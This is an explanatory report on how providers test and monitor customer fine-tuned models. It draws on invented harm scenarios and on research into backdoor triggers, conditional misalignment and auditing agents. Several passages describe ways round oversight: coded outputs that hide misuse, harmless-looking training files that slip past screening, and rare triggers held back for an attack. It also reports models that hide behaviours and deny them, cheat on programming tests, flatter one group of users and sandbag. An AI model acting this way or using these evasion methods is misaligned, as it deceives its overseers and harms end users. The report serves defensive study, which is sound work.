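# Monitoring the outputs of customer fine-tuned models after release

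## Fine-tuned models on a provider's servers and the harm they can do

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a house style, a specialist vocabulary or one narrow skill. Several companies let outside organisations fine-tune their models without sharing the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The organisation sends in its examples, and the company trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own servers. Monitoring after release means watching what this version produces once people use it.

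From here on, the *provider* is the company that holds the weights and runs the model. The *customer* is the person or organisation that has the model fine-tuned and then uses or offers the result. An *end user* uses the customer's product and may not know which model is behind it. The *original model* is the model before the customer's training, and the *fine-tuned model* is the model after it. The provider need not be the model's developer. Amazon's cloud business AWS has run fine-tuned copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and Microsoft runs fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This distinction matters for monitoring because the company that runs the model is the one that sees the traffic.

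### From a file of examples to a running model

The customer starts with a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, ten examples are enough to start a fine-tuning job, and improvements appear with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. One person can write that many examples by hand.

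The customer uploads the file and starts a training job, specifying the original model and a training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the example answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers supplied by the customer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer sets up a grader that scores the model's own attempts. The customer can also train in stages by starting from a model it has already fine-tuned.

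The provider then trains the model on its own machines. On Bedrock, its service for hosted models, AWS makes a separate copy of the original model that only that customer can use (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Google's customers choose the size of an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that the training adjusts. After training, OpenAI runs safety checks on the new model and blocks it if too many of its answers fail.

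When a model passes, OpenAI gives the customer an identifier for it, which the customer uses in requests as it would for an ordinary OpenAI model. Google's customers get an address on Google's servers that serves the same purpose. Customers can call the model, but its weights stay on the provider's servers.

From then on, the customer's software assembles a prompt for each use, often by adding its own instructions to an end user's words, and sends it to the provider. The provider's servers run the model and send the output back. The provider can therefore examine each output before or after delivery, keep a record of it, run the same prompt through the original model, or read the model's internal activity while it generates the output. The provider can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own servers. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026)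 reports that customers can do this with Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight coding model.

The provider can't always tell which person sent a request, though, because requests arrive under the customer's account, and one account may serve thousands of people. In November 2026 Google began letting resellers and apps with many users attach an anonymised label for each end user to their Gemini calls. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the label helps to attribute a violation to one person and so avoid action against a customer's whole project. Google receives the label only if the customer sends it.

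Customers have fine-tuned too many models, and those models process too much text, for people to monitor them by reading. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's interface, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). One of these organisations, the job site Indeed, used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them, and went from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. A Microsoft staff member posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

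### Four ways to harm

Most of these models presumably do what Indeed's did. The harmful ones fall into four situations, and which situation applies matters a good deal for monitoring. The examples below are invented.

**The customer misuses the model.** A fraudster wants messages that appear to come from a bank, which the original model refuses to write. He fine-tunes it on a few dozen examples of answers that comply with such requests, then uses the fine-tuned model to write the messages. The victims receive the messages but never use the model. The fraudster knows the model's purpose and controls both its training and its prompts, so he can also teach it a code that makes prompts and outputs look like gibberish to anyone at the provider who reads them.

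**The customer turns the model against the end users.** A company that sells investments might fine-tune the model behind its advice chat to steer anyone who mentions retirement towards the fund with the highest fees. The end users who lose money this way also write the prompts, inside whatever instructions the company adds, so the company can't hide the harm by asking them to write in code. The harmful answers pass through the provider's servers in plain language, but each one reads like ordinary sales advice, which helps the company avoid detection.

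**The customer's flawed data causes harm that nobody intended.** A pharmacy chain trains a model on ten years of staff replies to patients. Some of the older replies give a children's dose of a painkiller that doctors have since lowered. Nobody knows, including the pharmacy. Patients write the prompts and their children get the wrong dose. There is no concealment to defeat, but a monitor that looks for hate or violence has nothing to catch in a polite and confident answer with the wrong number in it. (Narrow training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the data, a separate problem that comes up later.)

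**An outsider has poisoned the data.** A software firm trains a coding assistant on answers from a public forum. Someone has planted answers there in which any code that uses a particular payment library contains a security hole. Neither the firm nor the provider knows this. The firm's programmers trigger the flaw with ordinary work prompts, and the damage falls on the firm and the people whose payments it handles. In other attacks, the outsider would also write the triggering prompt, for instance by sending a customer-service bot a message that contains a rare phrase.

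How useful a warning is depends on who already knows about the problem. The pharmacy and the software firm would want to hear about it at once, and they can correct their data and train again. If the provider sends the same warning to the fraudster or the investment company, they learn what to hide better next time. But the provider can rarely tell from a single flagged output which kind of customer produced it, because a wrong dose could come from an old file, a planted example or a malicious employee, and the text would be identical.

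### Targeted misbehaviour, triggers and output monitors

Nearly everything the investment adviser, the pharmacy's assistant and the coding assistant produce is fine. *Targeted misbehaviour* is harmful behaviour that a model shows only on certain topics, towards certain people or users, or in response to certain inputs. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that brings out the behaviour. The investment adviser's trigger is a mention of retirement, the pharmacy assistant's is a question about one medicine for a child, and the coding assistant's is the name of a library. A trigger need not be secret or strange, and the pharmacy assistant's is an everyday question that no one chose as a trigger.

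A *pre-release test* is any check of the training data or of the fine-tuned model that someone makes before the model can be used. An *output monitor* is any automated system that examines the model's outputs, or its internal activity while it produces them, after release. Targeted misbehaviour is awkward for the test because a model that never meets its trigger gives the tester no reason to worry. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that a provider tries 1,000 prompts drawn from the same kind of traffic that the model will later receive. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

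$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

The test misses the behaviour nine times in ten, but at Indeed's volume of 20 million messages a month, the same trigger would appear about 2,000 times in live traffic. This is the basic reason to monitor after release, though the monitor still has to recognise those 2,000 outputs as harmful among the other 19,998,000.

### Who offers fine-tuning in December 2026

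OpenAI, whose interface did much to make this kind of fine-tuning common, is leaving the market in stages, according to its notices to developers. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it extended this to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

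Existing fine-tuned models keep answering requests until the original model shuts down. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that date is 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model beyond its shutdown date, but does not say whether this includes fine-tuned versions.

On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted models, the same models last longer. Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases, ending training first and use later. Under its June 2026 schedule, existing customers can train until at least April 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will run until October 2027. New customers could start training only until the original models retired in October 2026. The fine-tuned versions therefore keep running on Foundry for a year after customers there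 lose access to the originals. Microsoft has changed these dates before, and in February it still planned to switch off fine-tuned GPT-4o at the end of March 2027.

In April, Microsoft (2026) opened training of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to customers in more than 13 of its regions, and by May it had reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in private preview.

Amazon Bedrock has lost most of the outside models that customers could fine-tune there. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, seven versions of Meta's Llama, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. AWS retired the Llama 3.2 models that month. It retired Claude 3 Haiku on 10 September in Oregon, the only region where customers could fine-tune it, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 became "Legacy" models on 30 September, and AWS's *Model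 lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. The only models from the July list that customers can still fine-tune are Amazon's own, except the image generator Nova Canvas, which AWS also shut down on 30 September. Customers who had already fine-tuned Llama 3.1 or 3.3 can still create new deployments of their tuned models, and can keep using them until the end of March 2027.

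Google, by contrast, is expanding fine-tuning on its cloud platform. Its Gemini API, the simpler of its two interfaces for developers, has had no model to fine-tune since May 2025, and in April 2026 Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* still directed developers to the cloud platform. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available there on 20 November 2026, with the tuned models served from Google's own endpoints. Google Cloud also added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models to its web console that autumn. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's strongest model; ten days earlier the company had released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it describes as its frontier model. OpenAI's customers are further behind, since the newest model they can tune by supervised training is GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

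Cloud providers also offer fine-tuning of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft had four in public preview in May, among them Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Amazon offers this mainly through SageMaker, a separate service from Bedrock. SageMaker added gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models in March (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). A host can monitor an open-weight model as closely as a closed one while it runs on the host's servers. But a customer who dislikes the monitoring can fine-tune the same original model on the same examples elsewhere, which a customer of Gemini or GPT-4.1 cannot do.

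After OpenAI's withdrawal stops customers from making new models on its platform, the old ones will still need monitoring for some time, and the gap is longer on other platforms. A customer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Foundry in February 2026 can run the resulting model for about twenty months, until October 2027. OpenAI runs its safety checks once, at the end of the training job. The customer can later rewrite the instructions around the model, build it into a different product or offer it to a different group of people without triggering new checks, because none of these changes requires a new training job.

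## What providers check before and after release

The investment company's slanted retirement adviser has to pass a provider's checks. Depending on the provider, these automated checks may cover the training file, the finished model, each live request and the pattern of use over time. Providers describe them mainly in help pages for developers, which explain how to deal with a rejection more clearly than they explain the test behind it.

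### Screening the training file

Microsoft screens customers' training files for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts, according to its page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If content in any category exceeds a set severity, the training job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and asks for corrected data. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. The page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the same rules apply to newer models such as GPT-4.1.

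AWS has run an automated check on Bedrock too. *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs whose materials may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms, and advises the customer to remove anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policies. AWS gives no categories or severity level. The message covers only Anthropic's terms, and customers can no longer fine-tune Anthropic's models on Bedrock. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning explains how to format the training file but doesn't mention screening it for harmful content, though OpenAI may screen files anyway.

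The investment company's file would probably pass any of these checks, because its example answers recommend a legal product in polite language. Some evidence suggests that harmless-looking files are a general problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight harmful training sets from earlier research. Basic content moderation could not detect them because each example looked harmless by itself.

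### Testing the finished model

When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. Three cover hate and threatening harassment, two cover self-harm, two cover sexual content (one for content involving minors), and two cover sensitive data. The remaining four are violence, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail in any one category.

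OpenAI's guide doesn't include the test's thresholds, number of examples, or prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful output a model can produce and still pass.

Microsoft tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it and scoring the answers for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training file. It announced these evaluations in May 2024, along with a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning, in a staff post (AliciaFrame, 2024). Customers can't deploy a model that produces harmful content at more than an acceptable rate, and they can't change the thresholds. The service records only whether the model is deployable. If an output monitor later flags the model, that record won't show whether it passed easily or barely.

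Both companies tell a customer whose model fails which categories it failed in. OpenAI suggests using this information to choose additional training data, and Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit the job. This helps a customer such as a pharmacy chain with some offensive messages in its archive, but a fraudster gets the same information, and Microsoft doesn't charge him for the failed attempt. Neither company's page mentions a limit on attempts.

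AWS warns customers in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may bill them for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find the model's responses inconsistent with the licence terms or policies of the model's developer. This implies that AWS tests the model's answers as well as the training files, but the document doesn't describe the tests.

Google's instructions for creating a tuning job include an optional evaluation after training, a preview feature that measures whatever the customer chooses. Google Cloud's example scores the fluency of the answers. The evaluation covers safety only if the customer writes a metric for it. Google may also run its own safety tests on tuned models, but the instructions don't mention any.

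A release test can also block a harmless model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests. The training data paired questions about data analysis with lists of steps for answering them. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the test was at fault rather than the model. One forum thread can't show how often this happens.

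OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits its purpose. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's platform for these evaluations was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, about five weeks before the last fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

### Harms outside the categories

The investment adviser would probably pass all of these tests. OpenAI's "advice" category covers only advice or guidance that violates its policies, and a recommendation for an expensive fund looks like many lawful recommendations. Microsoft has no comparable category.

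Other targeted misbehaviour fits these categories even less well. A purchasing assistant might find fault with one named supplier whenever a buyer asks for a comparison, or a coding assistant might leave out a security check only when it works on one client's software. Neither output contains hate, violence, sex or self-harm, or tells anyone how to commit a crime.

New categories would only partly solve this. A provider could add one for biased commercial advice, but the tester would still have to ask about the right supplier, which could be any company in the world. Whoever scores the answer would also need to know what a fair one looks like, since a criticism of a supplier may be true.

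Harms well inside the categories can also get through if the model shows them only in response to a trigger. Egler and colleagues trained all eight of their harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, and the models got past the defences in place in 2025. The researchers chose methods they knew worked, so we can't infer from the result what share of harmful models OpenAI misses. But it does show that a model can pass the checks and still give dangerous answers to someone who knows how to ask.

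### Filters on live requests

Once the model is in use, the provider can filter its answers before the customer receives them. Amazon does this for its Nova models with a separate moderation control, which it calls an output model. Customers with an approved business case can have this moderation adjusted for customised versions of Nova Lite and Nova Pro, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*. The adjustment can cover security (malware and malicious content), the group of safety, sensitive content and fairness, or all of these. Amazon does not adjust its controls against harm to children and breaches of privacy.

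Google makes a similar division for Gemini. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, some filters always block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information, while customers set the blocking thresholds for other kinds of harm. Microsoft's customers can also configure a content filter, but their settings don't affect the release test.

There are good reasons to let customers do this. A publisher of crime fiction needs descriptions of violence, and a security firm may need to discuss malware. But it also gives customers some control over a filter meant to catch their own misuse, so Amazon's approval step looks like a sensible precaution. The investment company wouldn't need to change any setting, because these lists of harms don't include biased recommendations.

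### Watching usage over time

A filter checks a single answer and either blocks it or lets it through. Abuse detection checks for violations across a customer's requests and can lead to action against the account. Both depend on classifiers, which are programs that assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to a piece of text.

AWS says it "may" run classifiers on inputs and outputs, and that this "may" include models fine-tuned on Bedrock. It uses the results to find recurring behaviour and may share them, without the underlying text, with the company that developed the model. No person reads the inputs or outputs. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* has nearly the same wording for customised Nova models on SageMaker.

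The wording matters because "may" reserves a right without committing the provider to use it. A newer edition of the Bedrock page, for AWS's European cloud, no longer mentions fine-tuned models. It says in general terms that Bedrock may use automated abuse detection. Its detailed rules cover particular OpenAI and Anthropic models, which customers can't fine-tune there.

Google also starts by using classifiers to monitor most of its own models. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts and have authorised employees assess them. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google applies these rules to its generative AI services as a whole and doesn't mention tuned models, so customers have to infer that the rules cover tuned Gemini models.

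OpenAI made the broadest claim, writing in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (20 August 2024) that "we continuously run automated safety evals on fine-tuned models and monitor usage". The post gave no method, frequency or results. The test described in OpenAI's developer guide runs once, when training ends. "Continuously" could mean that OpenAI repeatedly tests released models, or only that it tests each new model as it comes in.

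Even on the more generous reading, repeating the test may reveal little. A fine-tuned model doesn't change after release, so the same prompts will keep producing much the same answers. A repeated test would reveal something new mainly if OpenAI had added prompts or tightened its thresholds since the last one. It would still miss the investment adviser if it included no question about retirement.

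How much to trust each of these accounts depends on whether anyone outside the company can check it. Customers can see some results of OpenAI's and Microsoft's release tests, such as the failed job and the named categories, and researchers can submit a model to find out what gets through. AWS and Google state only that they may use classifiers and logging, respectively. The evidence for OpenAI's continuing tests is one sentence in a product announcement. Those tests may well exist, but outsiders can't tell what they catch.

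### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for information about the customer's use of Bedrock. If the customer doesn't reply, or won't or can't comply with the terms, AWS may suspend the customer's access to Bedrock. The newer European edition adds that AWS may suspend access to "any model", which would allow a narrower penalty.

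Google employees may contact a cloud customer for clarification. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google can suspend or terminate the customer's access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services. Losing Google Cloud services would be a very heavy penalty for a company that also keeps its databases and website there.

Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out a more gradual procedure for the Gemini API and AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models. Google may first email the customer to understand the use, then limit their access, then suspend it temporarily, and close the account only as a last resort for serious violations. A customer facing suspension or closure gets a link to appeal. The Gemini API no longer offers fine-tuning, so this written right of appeal doesn't cover the cloud customers who are tuning Gemini today.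 OpenAI's fine-tuning guide and Microsoft's page on safety evaluation cover rejected jobs but not penalties after release.

These procedures suit a customer who has made a mistake. A pharmacy chain that received an email about wrong doses would investigate. But the investment company could truthfully reply that it sells funds and that its adviser recommends them. To detect what this reply leaves out, the provider would need to compare what the model told people who mentioned retirement with what it told everyone else. Under the older Bedrock rules, AWS keeps no text that would allow this comparison. The documented warnings go to the customer, and the procedures do not provide for notifying the end users who received the bad advice.

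On their pages about testing and abuse detection, the providers do not report how many fine-tuned models they have blocked or suspended. Without these figures, few reported cases of abuse could mean either that customers rarely abuse fine-tuning or that providers rarely detect it.

### Auditing agents

Researchers have proposed more thorough checks before release. Egler and colleagues chose this stage because they wanted to stop harmful models before anyone used them, and monitoring typically finds harm only afterward. They left monitoring to later work but said it might improve their results.

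The auditor is an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools and decides its next step from the results. It receives the customer's training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It can read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole file, compare both models' answers to the same question, and run Python code. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories and adapt those prompts to patterns it found in the training file. After about 20 steps, it gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.

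The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited the eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each. The researchers then measured the share of harmful-model audits that scored above a threshold set to give a fixed rate of false alarms on the harmless models. This share depended heavily on the tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
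|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training file, questions and adaptable benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with file summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questions alone were almost useless, because the agent didn't know what to ask. The fixed benchmark, which is the closest in the table to the release tests that providers run today, also did badly. The big improvement came when the agent could read the training file, guess what the model had learned and test that guess. Egler and colleagues' headline figure, 56.2%, comes from the version of the agent that had every tool.

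That figure depends heavily on a single audit. The harmless models account for only 100 audits, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. When the researchers raised the threshold to exclude it, detection with all the tools dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%. Five harmless models are also very few to represent everything that ordinary customers build.

Even a 1% false positive rate would create a lot of work at the scale of a real provider. Suppose customers train 100,000 models, 100 of which are harmful. If the published rates held, the audits would flag about 56 of the harmful models and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about one in 19 flagged models would be harmful. Reviewing about a thousand models by hand would be laborious but possible. Rejecting them all automatically would anger about a thousand customers, nearly all of them innocent.

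Some of the false alarms reflected real weaknesses in the models' safeguards. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it to, and a more skilful auditing agent will find more of these weaknesses. A better agent might therefore catch more harmful models but also raise more alarms about harmless ones, so it is hard to predict how using a stronger model than Sonnet 4 would change the results.

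Detection improved when a second-level agent reviewed ten separate audits. It read their conclusions and could look up their full records and make further checks. With only the training file and questions to both models, this method detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. However, the provider would pay for eleven investigations instead of one.

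An agent of this kind might well catch the investment adviser. It could notice in the training file that every answer about retirement recommends the same fund, then ask both models about retirement and compare their answers. But the experiment didn't measure how often that would work. The researchers confirmed that each of their harmful models would give harmful answers to the benchmark's prompts, and a model that only slants its advice would not. They also expect that an agent might miss triggers based on meaning, such as a topic, and that customers might write training files to confuse or distract it. They consider the method unready for production because harmful models would still often get through.

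### Making a model describe what it has learned

An auditor could also question the fine-tuned model about itself, but models describe their own behaviour unreliably, and a customer can train one to deny what it does. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on that makes the answers more informative. The add-on is an adapter, the same kind of component that Google's customers train.

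The researchers started from one original model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and trained hundreds of versions of it, each with a behaviour that they had chosen. One version, for instance, introduced errors only when someone asked it to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter across these versions, so that each version, with the adapter attached, would describe its own behaviour when asked. Formally, they minimised

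$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave version $i$ its behaviour, $A$ is the adapter, $x$ is a question about unusual behaviour and $y$ is the correct description. The training adjusts only $A$. Because the same adapter has to work for every version, it can't simply memorise one answer. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

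Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models covertly trained to comply with harmful requests, a kind of behaviour absent from the adapter's own training. They made five attempts per model. In each attempt, software condensed the answers into five guesses about what the model had learned, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The method correctly identified what seven of the nine models had learned at least once, and it succeeded in 57.8% of all attempts.

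These results are similar to Egler and colleagues', but the two experiments used different models and scoring, so their figures can't be used to rank them. All nine models in the adapter experiment were harmful, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate, which is the number a provider would most want before blocking a paying customer.

The adapter looks more promising for harms outside the usual categories. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them, an agent with the adapter and ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. One of the hidden behaviours was subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, which is much closer to slanted advice about a company than anything in OpenAI's 13 categories.

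One model gave flattering feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Neither this model nor one that cheated on programming tests ever disclosed its behaviour when asked directly. In a separate experiment with these two behaviours, a simpler version of the adapter produced correct descriptions in 22% and 26% of answers. The questioner didn't need to know the trigger, which is a major advantage over a fixed set of test prompts when the misbehaviour is targeted.

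The descriptions can be wrong. When the researchers looked for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers from two models that did it and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. A provider could use such a report as a reason to test the model for the behaviour described, but the report alone would be poor grounds for a suspension.

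Customers' models would also be messier than most of those in the experiments, because a single training file can teach a house style, a product range, several habits of phrasing and one harmful preference. Shenoy and colleagues tested one model with 52 trained behaviours, and the adapter revealed 16 of them. Because the adapter also depends on the original model, a provider would have to create hundreds of training versions for each model it lets customers fine-tune, and do so again for the model's successor, but it could then query each customer's version quickly.

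## When live traffic shows what the tests missed

A release test can catch the investment adviser only if the tester thinks to ask about retirement. With output monitoring, nobody has to guess the trigger, because end users and customers supply it, and every harmful answer passes through the provider's servers.

This is the main argument for monitoring, but a monitor can also miss a harmful answer. What live traffic reveals therefore depends on how often the trigger appears and whether the monitor detects the harmful answer that follows.

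### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that a harmful behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of requests. A test of $n$ prompts, drawn at random from the same kind of traffic, meets the behaviour at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In the earlier example, with one case in 10,000 requests, 1,000 test prompts give about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one case. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs roughly $3/p$ prompts, or 30,000 here.

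Low rates of misbehavior are common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT. They found 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers and 3.7 in the self-harm category. At the self-harm rate, a tester would need about 81,000 representative prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

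Test prompts need to be representative of live traffic. If none of them touches the topic where a behaviour appears, the test will miss that behaviour, however many prompts it includes. For example, a million questions about cooking won't show how a model talks about pensions.

Live traffic has losses of its own. Let $t$ be the share of requests that contain the trigger, $m$ the share of those in which the model actually misbehaves, and $r$ the monitor's *recall*, the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The chance of at least one correct flag in $n$ requests is then

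$$1 - (1 - t\,m\,r)^n.$$

A monitor with 50% recall will produce about ten correct flags per million requests if one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and the model misbehaves in a fifth of those cases. False alarms may well outnumber the correct flags. The provider would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one correct flag. If recall is zero, as it probably is for the investment adviser, more traffic won't produce any correct flags.

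### Who would notice, and when

The table shows how this reasoning applies to the fraudster, the investment company, the pharmacy chain and the software firm. Its entries are judgements about invented cases, not measurements.

| Situation | Does the trigger occur in traffic? | Who could notice? | How late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster misuses the model | Yes, from the first day, though perhaps in code | The provider, if its monitor can read the text | After the first messages have gone out |
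| Investment company steers its end users | Yes, whenever someone mentions retirement | Someone who compares many answers | Months or years, if ever |
| Pharmacy's old data contains a wrong dose | Yes, whenever a parent asks about that medicine | A pharmacist, a careful parent, or a monitor that checks doses | After the first wrong answer, perhaps after a child falls ill |
| Outsider poisons the coding assistant's data | Yes, whenever a programmer uses the payment library | A code reviewer or a security scanner | Before the code ships, or after a break-in |

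Monitoring live traffic could help the pharmacy and the software firm most, because the trigger comes up in their ordinary work, but only if the monitor can detect an incorrect dose or a security hole.

Monitoring helps less when an outsider plants a rare trigger phrase and saves it for an attack. The phrase may not appear in traffic until then, in which case the provider could prevent a second attack but not the first.

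### Models that misbehave only on cue

The best evidence on fine-tuned closed models comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A change this broad should be fairly easy to find before release, because many general questions reveal it.

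A narrower version is much harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, as customers do. In one training set of recipes, the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. The researchers then asked the model general questions in two versions, one of which related to fish or the sea.

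When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a tester who relied on that score and the plain questions would have had no reason to look further.

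Other training data produced the same pattern, with cues that look even less like a warning sign.

| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful conversation | GPT-4o | Instruction to write the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | The same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
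| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the third row, a further round of training on good examples repaired nearly all the misbehaviour that the standard questions could find, but a little remained when the cue was present. A pharmacy chain that discovers bad data would therefore do better to correct the file and retrain from the original model than to add a corrective round.

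Betley and his co-authors had used the teaching data in 2025 as a control, because the requests gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, and they found no broad misalignment from it. Researchers, including some from the original team, later found misalignment when they phrased their questions like the training prompts. The effect also depended on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue. A provider's general test can miss this kind of problem, as the people who built the dataset did.

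Live traffic tends to contain cues of this kind that a general safety test lacks, because customers usually train on examples that resemble the requests they expect. For example, a coding company's users ask for Python strings. A tester can include some of these cues earlier by copying the form of the training examples, much as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent adapted its questions to the training file.

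A provider can learn only so much from the experiments. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so they measured what cues do but not how often cues appear in customers' traffic. They also trained with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, so the results can't show whether such models would pass OpenAI's release test. And many of the misaligned answers were blatant, such as praise for Nazis, which a classifier is much more likely to catch than a polite recommendation of an expensive fund.

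### The weights stay fixed while their surroundings change

After release, a customer can connect a model to new tools, as well as change its instructions or its users. A shopping assistant that could only answer questions in January may be placing orders by June. Its mistakes can then lead to wrong purchases, even though nobody has retrained the model.

A single new sentence in the instructions can also bring out misbehaviour. In a separate paper, Betley and other researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, which became a trigger. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but it adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned when asked to use that format.

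Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to account for odd behavior in the training examples, in the hope that the model won't repeat it elsewhere. It seemed to work when the models received no other instructions, since nine of ten almost never claimed to be Hitler, even when the prompt asked for the unusual format. But when the researchers added "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models claimed to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers, while others stayed at zero. A customer could add a similar instruction months after release without knowing it might have this effect.

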